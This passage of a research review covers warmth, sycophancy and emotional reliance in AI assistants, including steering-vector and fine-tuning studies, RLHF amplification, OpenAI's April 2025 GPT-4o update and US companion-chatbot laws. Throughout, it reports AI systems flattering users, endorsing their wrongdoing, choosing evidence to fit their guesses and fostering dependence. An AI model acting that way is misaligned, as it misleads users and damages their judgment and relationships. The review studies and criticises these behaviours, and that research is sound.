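The other method leaves those numbers alone and changes the model's activity while it is writing. Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers called an activation. A steering vector is a direction in the space of these activations. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the simplest way to compute one, which is to take the average activation for examples that show a trait and subtract the average for examples that don't.

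Suppose an activation had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for warm replies and (1, 3) for cold ones. The steering vector would be the difference, (4, −1). If the model's activation were (2, 2), adding the whole vector would give (6, 1), adding half would give (4, 1.5), and subtracting it would give (−2, 3). Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Researchers can multiply the vector by any value to control how strongly it is applied.

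Steering works better for some traits than others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found across 36 datasets that vectors worked best when the differences within pairs of examples pointed in much the same direction. When the differences were scattered, their average described few of them well. A single vector for empathy may also be too simple. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) computes a separate vector for each of several components of empathy.

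### More errors from warmer models

Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,617 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, after GPT-4o had rewritten all 3,667 replies. Under the instructions in the study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o had to keep every fact while adding reassurance, informal language and the tone of a trusted friend. It also had to validate the user's feelings, so the training covered more than friendliness.

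The researchers trained GPT-4o itself and four open models of different sizes on the results. They then compared each warm model with its original on 1,625 questions with clear answers, covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The originals got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, with the largest rise in medicine (8.6 points) and the smallest in trivia (4.9). The abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worse cases.

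In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, most models will confirm that coughing to stop a heart attack is a hoax, but a warm model might call it "an interesting response".

The gap between warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote:

| Message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
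| Question with admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Question with the user's own wrong answer | 11.0 |
| Question with a wrong answer and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no clear difference. The result for sadness matters most for emotional reliance, because people often turn to an assistant when they are low. The warm models made 11 points more errors when the user stated a false belief, but they already made about 7 points more when the user stated no belief, so only about 4 points come from greater agreement with the user.

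### Warmth or fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever examples it uses, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average gap from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

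The researchers also retrained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. This is fairly strong evidence that something about the warm style caused the loss of accuracy. But a concise, direct style might itself protect accuracy, so the cold models aren't a neutral comparison. Simply instructing the models to be warm sometimes produced a similar but smaller and less consistent loss.

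The study's final version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026), a partial replication from October, disputes its explanation. This team, which is different from Shi, Fang and colleagues, rebuilt the training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations. They trained three small models on the warm rewrites and, separately, on the original replies. Three of their tests used the same question sets as the earlier study. The table gives the change in accuracy from the untrained model, in percentage points.

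| Model | Misconceptions: original replies | Misconceptions: warm replies | Trivia: original replies | Trivia: warm replies | Medicine: original replies | Medicine: warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −9 | −9 | −2 | −6 | −2 | −3 |
| Qwen | −9 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −3 | −4 |
| DeepSeek | −3 | −2 | −14 | −5 | −10 | −9 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones. It was lower with the warm replies in four of the nine comparisons and higher in another four. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the drop is a mismatch between the long chats in the training data and the single questions in the tests.

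Both teams could be right about the models they tested. The replication used ten times as many conversations and only models with about 8 billion parameters. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold comparison used only larger models, and their only model that lost general knowledge was the smallest. Perhaps any such training degrades small models, while larger ones degrade mainly with warm training. Training a large model on the unaltered replies would help settle this.

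The replication provides much less evidence about sycophancy, because the untrained models already gave the sycophantic answer more than 93% of the time on its test. That left little room for warmth to increase the rate. Kirk and colleagues found a clear link using a steering vector for relationship-seeking. As they increased it from its lowest setting to its highest, sycophantic answers rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. Within the narrower range they used with people, scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model's. The link between warmth and sycophancy therefore looks better supported than the general loss of accuracy, although relationship-seeking includes more than warmth.

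### Four weeks at five doses

Kirk and colleagues built their vector to find out how a relationship-seeking model affects its users. They define relationship-seeking as humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. They wrote pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding, and trained the vector so that adding it made the first kind more likely and subtracting it made the second more likely.

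They applied steering to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, at strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1, where 0 is the model's normal behaviour. Steering had a practical advantage over written instructions because it kept the model's manner more stable. When simulated users asked for a different manner partway through a conversation, models following instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

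The researchers randomly assigned each of the 2,028 British adults from their survey to one of the five doses. Participants talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. About nine in ten people stayed to the end.

On scales from 0 to 100, people rated the relationship-seeking models 7.4 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones and 5.4 points more likeable, but no more helpful. Their appeal peaked at +0.5 and fell at +1, where the model's displays of emotion may have put people off. The advantage in engagement also shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth, partly because people came to like the relationship-avoiding models more.

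Attachment followed a similar curve across the doses, again peaking at +0.5, but changed differently over time. People with relationship-seeking models were 6.0 points sadder when the week's conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month, mostly in the last week. They felt less understood by the model as the month went on. By the end they were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. On average, participants still saw their model as more like a tool than a friend, but those with relationship-seeking models rated it 14.5 points closer to "friend" than those with relationship-avoiding ones did.

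At the end of the study, participants made a choice that gives some evidence beyond questionnaires. The researchers told them that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, which took extra time for no extra pay, and 44% did. Participants' odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as those of a separate group who had talked to the model only once, though the researchers hadn't assigned people to the two groups at random. Averaged over the doses, relationship-seeking made no significant difference, and many people said goodbye even to the coldest model, so some may have done it just to be polite.

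Kirk and colleagues describe the overall pattern using an idea from addiction research, that people can keep "wanting" something while "liking" it less. They classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their sadness at stopping rose while their enjoyment fell. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person will show this pattern. If the conversations are also personal, the estimate is one more for every 11.

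These figures are less alarming than they sound. The classification depends only on whether each measure went up or down, not on how much it changed. The study measured "wanting" with a single weekly question about sadness, and the rise came mostly when participants knew the study was about to end. Someone who was slightly bored by the conversations and slightly sad on the last day could have met the criteria.

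The evidence for a lack of benefit is more convincing. Relationship-seeking models increased people's desire for their company but did not measurably improve their emotional or social health. After four weeks, the difference in emotional health between people with relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05 either way. The difference in social health, which covers loneliness and social contact, was 0.04 and not statistically significant. Relationship-seeking models did improve people's mood by 2.5 points straight after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

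The topic may have mattered too. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The personal group was no worse off than people who had only one conversation, while the policy group was somewhat better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal conversations took up time that could have gone to something more useful. As with the goodbyes, that comparison wasn't randomised.

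The trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of humour and claims of lived experience, because the same vector controlled all three. A kind model that never claimed lived experience might produce less attachment. Ordinary assistants are already somewhat relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that this tendency increased each year. The median 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28, roughly halfway between normal Llama and the dose that produced the most attachment.

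### Attempts at warmth without the costs

A model can be warm and accurate in a single reply, as in the antibiotics example, but getting it to do this reliably is harder. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together in training, or using examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues tried fitting the tone to the subject. They made 4,803 training examples that resembled their tests and wrote two sets of replies. One set was warm throughout, while the other was direct for mathematics, firm when the user pressed for agreement, professional for medicine, and warm for emotional support. With these better-matched examples, even the models trained on the all-warm replies stayed within 3 points of the original models on trivia, misconceptions and medical knowledge.

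But on a test of whether pressure makes a model contradict what it otherwise states as true, the all-warm models lost 23, 9 and 13 points, while the models with a fitted tone lost 8, gained 20 and lost 6. This is some evidence that constant warmth does some harm, even though Shi, Mehreen and colleagues attribute the problem mostly to the data. The fitted set also taught firm disagreement directly, so tone may not account for the whole difference. It had drawbacks too, including a loss of 11 points on a coding test for one model and less consistent gains in empathy.

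Steering a model away from sycophancy can also make it less warm, because the directions for the two traits overlap. When Ogasawara and colleagues reduced a model's sycophancy from 85.0% to 46.0%, its warmth fell from 61.5% to 26.5%. Adding the warmth vector as well brought warmth back only to 30.0%. They then changed the coordinates so that moving along one trait left the other's coordinate unchanged. This raised warmth substantially, to 43.0%, with sycophancy at 51.5%, but the model was still much less warm than it had been originally.

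Current models show the same tension when the only change is a written instruction. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found them often sycophantic but rarely cold. An instruction to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made seven of them withhold deserved validation significantly more often. About half of these new failures were severe. In a smaller test of four models, an accuracy instruction that explicitly allowed warmth still had this side effect in two.

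OpenAI has had to correct its models for both flattery and coldness. It began withdrawing the overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 after three days. That August, after users complained that GPT-5 was too cold, OpenAI made it warmer, with more phrases such as "good question" and "great start", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. OpenAI said that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy". Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that the company hadn't explained how praising users' messages differs from sycophancy. The objection is fair if the model praises questions regardless of their quality.

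In December 2025 OpenAI began letting users set ChatGPT's warmth to more, less or default (Engadget, *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, 2025). OpenAI's help page illustrates the warmer setting with a reply to someone who wants tips for a job interview. The reply begins "You've got this", which is kind, but the model can't verify that it's true.

The setting lets people who dislike a chatty assistant turn the warmth down. It is less clear that the setting protects people at risk of relying on an assistant, since they may be the most likely to turn the warmth up. They may also base their choice on a few pleasant conversations, but in Kirk and colleagues' trial a friendlier model lost more than half of its initial advantage by the twentieth conversation.

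## Sycophancy and its effects on users

Most early research on sycophancy dealt with factual sycophancy, in which an assistant agrees with a user's mistake, such as the claim that Nice is the capital of France. Training a model to be warmer seems to make factual sycophancy more common.

Social sycophancy is unwarranted validation of a user's conduct or self-image. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". The reply contradicts the user, so a test that checks only for agreement would miss the sycophancy. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), whose *ELEPHANT* is a set of tests for social sycophancy, describe it as excessive protection of the user's "face", the image people want to have of themselves.

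Social sycophancy is harder to establish because there is no correct answer to check a response against. Reassuring someone who left a party early, for example, isn't sycophantic if they did nothing wrong. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, and 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI. The experts mostly counted open flattery as sycophancy but disagreed about softened feedback and a reassuring tone. Researchers have also studied these subtler behaviours much less. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered open agreement with a factual or logical error, while only five covered comforting people through tone or by avoiding unwelcome feedback.

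Different definitions of sycophancy can reverse a model's ranking. One benchmark, which tests whether models give in to mistaken objections, ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT ranked Gemini the least. A company's claim to have reduced sycophancy therefore means little unless the company specifies which kind. The definition also matters in law, since California defines sycophancy by statute.

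### How preference training produces sycophancy

Suppose a user writes, "I ignored my sister's calls for a week because she criticised my new job. That was fair, wasn't it?" The model produces two answers. One assures her she was right to protect herself. The other sympathises about the criticism but suggests a week of silence probably hurt her sister too. A rater picks the better answer, and the developer collects many such choices.

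The developer then trains a reward model, a separate program that gives every answer a score, so that the scores predict which answer raters will pick. The usual formula is called the Bradley–Terry model:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. If they are equal, the formula gives 50%. If A scores 0.2 higher, it gives 55%, and if A scores 2 higher, it gives 88%.

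Finally, the developer trains the assistant to give answers that score higher, while limiting how far it can move from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the effect of this step in an idealised case. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training.) In that case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score), where β represents how strongly training favours high scores, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

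Suppose raters only slightly prefer agreement and pick the answer that takes the user's side 55% of the time, which corresponds to a score advantage of 0.2. Suppose also that the model takes the user's side in 20% of its answers before preference training. The values of β below are illustrative.

| Training pressure (β) | Answers that take the user's side |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 40% |
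| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

The share can rise far above 55% because training favours whichever answer scores higher, even if the difference is small, rather than matching how often raters picked each answer. By the same arithmetic, if raters had preferred the candid answer 55% of the time, a pressure of 10 would have reduced agreement from 20% to about 3%.

Raters who dislike blatant flattery may not prevent this. Suppose nine in ten agreeable answers score 0.2 above the candid answer, while the tenth is so fawning that it scores 3 below. The agreeable answers then score lower on average than the candid one, so very light training makes agreement slightly rarer. At a pressure of 10, however, the fawning answers have almost disappeared and the milder agreeable ones make up about 62% of all answers. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible.

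Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect the problem is worst when the person who wrote the message also rates the answers, but they didn't test this.

Researchers tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions. Generating several replies and keeping the one with the highest score increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. Preference training can therefore make a model more sycophantic on some questions and more honest on others.

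These results concern factual sycophancy. The best evidence that people also reward social sycophancy comes from the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which participants rated replies that took their side 9% to 15% higher in quality.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic at a time when it had about 500 million weekly users. In a longer account a week after the update, OpenAI wrote that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

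The update combined several changes, including changes to memory and to the freshness of the model's data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. With thumbs ratings, the person who wrote the message also judges the reply, which is the arrangement that Shapira and colleagues suspect is worst. For example, a user who has just asked whether it was fair to ignore her sister is unlikely to judge the answer neutrally.

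OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, so it relied on the positive results and released the update. An A/B test of how much people like a model is badly suited to detecting sycophancy, because a model that tells people what they want to hear will tend to do well on it.

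By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. The company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). It promised to test for sycophancy before releasing models and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B test results look good.

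The episode fits the theory well, but it doesn't prove that the thumbs ratings were the main cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no comparison with the same update without the new reward.

### Taking the user's side in a conflict

In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues measured social sycophancy in eleven models. Four came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other seven were open models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. The researchers gave the models three sets of messages and used a language model to judge whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

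| Messages | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for general advice | 39% | About 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature | No comparison | 47% |

In the headline result, the models endorsed users' conduct 49% more often than people did. According to Stanford (2026), where most of the researchers work, this figure covers the general advice and the Reddit posts. It appears to be a difference in percentage points, averaged over gaps of 48 and 51 points, because a relative increase from 0% would be meaningless. The Decoder also interprets the results for general advice as percentage points, with gaps of 38 to 55 points for individual models. On general advice, the models endorsed the user more than twice as often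 as people did, a much larger difference than "49% more often" suggests.

Other details make the results less dramatic. People endorsed none of the Reddit posters because the researchers had picked posts on which the community had ruled against the poster. The rates for advice and harmful acts also leave out replies that took no clear side. For a typical model, only about 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful acts counted, so the 47% amounts to roughly a tenth of all 6,560.

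Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or critical chatbot for eight turns.

The supportive replies made people in the imagined disputes 43% to 62% more convinced that they were in the right, and 21% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were smaller for real conflicts, at 25% and 10%. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. People also trusted the sycophantic model 6% to 9% more, and in both the imagined and the real conflicts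 were about 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions.

One experiment also varied the tone of the replies. A warm, humanlike style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A less warm assistant could presumably do much the same damage if it still took the user's side. In another experiment, researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply. People who believed it came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much. Reminding people that the chatbot is a machine might therefore do little to protect them from bad advice.

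The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral chatbot to separate the effect of validation from that of criticism, which may have made people humbler and so caused some of the difference. In the real conflicts, nobody established who had been in the right, so some participants may have deserved the support. The researchers also measured participants' intentions immediately afterwards and didn't follow up to see whether they made up with anyone.

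### How a careful reasoner can be misled

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that sycophancy can mislead even people who weigh evidence carefully. If a chatbot selects evidence to suit a user's guess and she doesn't know it, she can draw the right conclusion from each piece of evidence and still go wrong.

Their example is a game in which a player tries to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. Suppose she thinks two rules are equally likely: "even numbers that go up by two" and "any even numbers", and that one in ten random sets of even numbers goes up by two. She tells the chatbot that she favours the first rule, and it offers 8-10-12 as another example.

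Under the first rule every example would look like this, but under the second only one in ten would. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a belief on new evidence, the odds in favour of the first rule become 10 to 1, or 91%. A second such example raises them to 100 to 1, or 99%. This reasoning would be sound if the examples were random, but the chatbot chose them to fit her guess. She would have seen the same ones whichever rule was true, so they gave her no evidence for either. Batista and Griffiths prove that a chatbot like this does not change the average belief of many users with different guesses, even though each user tends to become more certain.

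They tested the idea on 557 people, who played three rounds of the game with GPT-5.1. The true rule was that all three numbers had to be even.

| Examples the chatbot gave | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 gave by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

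Players given random examples found the rule five times as often as those using ordinary GPT-5.1. Among players using a version instructed to praise them enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule, so praise doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Examples that fitted a player's guess could also fit the true rule, so the chatbot didn't have to lie, and a test of factual accuracy would have found no errors in the examples.

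The game took about five minutes, and nobody had a personal stake in the answer. GPT-5.1 may also have treated a player's guess as a request for examples of it, which is a less worrying explanation than a general tendency to please. Still, the same thing could happen in a personal conversation. Someone who suspects that a friend is avoiding her might ask ChatGPT for signs of it and get an accurate list that doesn't mention that a busy friend would behave the same way. The experiment didn't test such beliefs, which may be harder to shift.

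### From agreement to reliance

Sycophancy could deepen emotional reliance if people who feel understood by an assistant return to it, begin to prefer it to their friends, and eventually depend on it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested several of these steps in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In their longest experiment, they randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. The neutral version provides a comparison that the study in *Science* lacked.

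| Possible step towards reliance | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The user feels understood | Measured in repeated conversations |
| The user comes back | Measured only as an intention |
| The user prefers AI to friends and family for advice | Measured as an inclination: people's lead over AI was 0.37 points smaller than with a neutral chatbot, on a seven-point scale |
| Time with other people becomes less satisfying | Measured: 5.51 with a sycophantic chatbot and 5.70 with a neutral one, out of 7 |
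| The user spends less time with other people | Measured, with no significant difference |
| The user becomes lastingly dependent, at a cost to the rest of life | Inferred |
| Ratings from such users make later models more sycophantic | Inferred from the theory and the April 2025 update |

The measured effects are small, and those of ordinary use may be smaller still, because Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics in which validation could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. But the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, and an assistant with memory could have a stronger effect. The effects weren't concentrated among people with weak social networks, so friends may offer less protection than one would hope.

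The drop in satisfaction seems to come partly from comparing people with the chatbot. Participants who used the neutral version felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI. For those who used the sycophantic version, the gap was only 0.13 points. They didn't feel significantly less understood by other people than the neutral group did, so the gap narrowed mostly because they felt better understood by the chatbot. The researchers estimate that this narrower gap accounts for 41% of the drop in satisfaction, but they couldn't assign the gap at random, so this estimate is less certain than the drop itself.

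A separate experiment with 592 people suggests why someone might not call a friend about a problem. After one conversation with the sycophantic version, people expected it to take slightly more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand their problem. They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about it enough. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't record whether participants later talked to that person about the problem.

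People may also choose sycophancy when they have alternatives. When 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes a similar pattern in Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In rare cases the conversations undermined people's ability to make their own decisions, yet those users initially rated them positively. If a company trained a model on such ratings, it could reward the conversations that did the most harm. This makes the last step in the table plausible, though nobody has shown it happening over successive models.

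### Sycophancy in 2026 models

In its April 2026 study of personal guidance, Anthropic used a classifier to look for sycophancy. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, and gave praise in proportion to merit. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In relationship conversations, Claude sometimes agreed that an absent partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, or interpreted ordinary friendliness as romantic interest because the user asked it to.

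Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back against Claude's answer (18%) as when they didn't (9%). Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. This is a concern for people who rely on an assistant emotionally, since someone who badly wants reassurance may well keep asking until they get it.

Anthropic's 9% comes from a sample of ordinary requests for guidance, while the 51% in *Science* comes from disputes in which readers had already ruled against the user. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that Claude is far less sycophantic than the models in the *Science* study. Anthropic also used a Claude model as the classifier, and it may overlook some of the same things as the model it was judging.

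Anthropic used these findings to train Claude Opus 4.7. Claude wrote two replies to each invented relationship problem, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. This method still compares answers, but it replaces the human rater, who may enjoy being agreed with. Anthropic then tested the new model by having it continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic notes that the two models also differ in other ways, so it can't say how much the new training data contributed.

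Making a model less sycophantic can also make it colder, as *FIGS* found with instructions to prioritise accuracy. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

OpenAI's progress is harder to judge from its own reports. In 2025 OpenAI listed lower sycophancy among the main advances of GPT-5, but Ye and colleagues point out that the model remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests personal advice. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of emotional reliance among users under 18. That test isn't designed to measure sycophancy. A model could presumably do well on it by encouraging a teenager to talk to their parents, while still taking the teenager's side in every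 argument with them.

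## How American laws define a companion chatbot

Companies mostly decide for themselves how to test for sycophancy and emotional reliance, but American states have begun to set rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), legislators in 34 states had proposed 98 chatbot bills by early 2026, and about half of that year's bills concerned companion chatbots. Whether such a law protects someone who confides in ChatGPT depends on its definition of a companion chatbot, which is usually a sentence or two followed by a list of exceptions.

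### Capability, behaviour and intent

The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that studies data protection, identifies three influential models for defining a companion chatbot: by what it is able to do, by how it behaves in conversation, or by what its developer intended.

California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. The text in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025) describes a chatbot that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by seeming human and keeping up a relationship over several conversations. The definition doesn't depend on how the company markets the chatbot or whether a particular user wants company.

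New York enacted a behaviour-based definition the same year, in bill S-3008C. *Section 1700* (New York State Senate, 2025) covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by doing all three of the following: using information from earlier conversations to personalise new ones, asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions", and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

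The intent-based definition comes from the GUARD Act, a federal bill that Senator Josh Hawley and others introduced in October 2025 to keep minors away from AI companions. The original text, which U.S. Congress' *GUARD Act* (2026) shows struck out before its replacement, covered chatbots "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, emotional contact or therapy-like conversation.

These labels don't fit the laws' texts exactly. New York's definition also contains the words "designed to" and exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, so intent matters there too. The GUARD Act's label no longer fits the Senate version, because the Judiciary Committee replaced the definition in May 2026. The new definition is mostly based on behaviour and covers a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction in either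 of two ways. The first is to show persistent affection for the user or engage in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". The second is to have a lasting persona and present itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. The House version, H.R. 8623, keeps the old "designed to" wording, according to the text from U.S. Congress.

### Laws for any public chatbot

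Some states have avoided defining a companion chatbot by regulating chatbots more broadly. *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) describes two versions. The first, which appeared in a Nebraska bill, covers chatbots open to the public, with long lists of exceptions. The second, which appeared in two Iowa proposals, covers any program that accepts open-ended input and gives answers its developer hasn't fully determined in advance.

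Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska all enacted broad chatbot laws in 2026. Colorado and Iowa require companies to remind every user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human, according to the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026). Idaho and Nebraska require a disclosure for everyone but these reminders only for minors. All four states also restrict chatbots from providing therapy or other health services.

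A broad law can protect someone who confides in a writing assistant without anyone having to show that the assistant is a companion, but a programmer who spends all day working on a database also gets the same reminders.

### Five products under the same definitions

The table applies the definitions to five products. The last column uses the version for chatbots open to the public, with its usual exceptions. The answers are interpretations of the wording, and a court could disagree with several of them.

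| Product | California SB 243 | New York S-3008C | GUARD Act, October 2025 | GUARD Act, May 2026 | Public-chatbot model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant with memory | Probably covered | Probably not | Arguable | Arguable | Covered |
| The same assistant under a workplace licence | Depends on how staff use it | Probably not | Arguable | Probably not | Not covered |
| Customer-service bot that handles refunds | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not | Probably not | Not covered |
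| Smart speaker that sets timers and plays music | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not | Probably not | Not covered |
| Romantic companion app | Covered | Covered if it asks about feelings unprompted | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Only romantic apps fall under nearly every definition. General assistants are the hardest to classify, and whether a definition covers them often depends on one or two words.

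California's SB 243 exempts a bot that is "used only for" customer service, a business's operations, certain kinds of productivity and analysis, internal research or technical assistance. An assistant with memory can clearly sustain a personal conversation, so its provider would have to rely on this exemption. But people also use ChatGPT to talk about their relationships, and even a small share of such messages means it isn't used "only" for productivity. Under New York's wording, a company could answer that its assistant is still "primarily" for efficiency or research.

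The Californian exemption is awkward to apply to workplace licences. If a law firm buys an assistant for its staff and an employee starts talking to it about her divorce after hours, the exemption, read literally, no longer applies to the assistant, even though the firm knows nothing about the conversation. A court might instead consider why the firm bought the software. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many bills don't specify whether an exemption depends on a chatbot's main purpose.

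New York avoids most of this difficulty with a separate exemption for systems that a business uses solely for internal purposes or employee productivity. It also counts people as users only if they use a companion for personal purposes. Coverage under the amended GUARD Act depends on whether a company offers the chatbot to the public.

EFF, a digital rights group, argues that even the amended GUARD Act could cover a customer-service bot that responds kindly to a frustrated customer. The bill exempts bots that can only give limited replies within a narrow purpose, so EFF's worry applies mainly to service bots that will talk about anything. Even these would be covered only if they simulated a sustained relationship or emotional interaction.

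California exempts a stand-alone smart speaker only if it doesn't sustain a relationship or produce replies likely to provoke emotion. If a software update adds a language model that remembers that the owner had a bad week, the speaker loses its exemption and probably becomes a companion chatbot.

### Unprompted questions

In New York, whether an assistant meets the definition often depends on who brings up feelings. Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she feels guilty about a fight with her partner, and it asks what she wishes she had said. The question is emotional, but it responds to her message, so it probably doesn't count. If she asks for a soup recipe the next day and the assistant first asks whether she is still upset, that question is unprompted.

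A developer could therefore stay outside the law by training an assistant to respond warmly to feelings but never to bring them up. That might make the assistant less intrusive, but it wouldn't prevent reliance. DiNello brought up her loneliness herself, and someone like her could become just as attached to an assistant that always waited for her to mention her feelings first.

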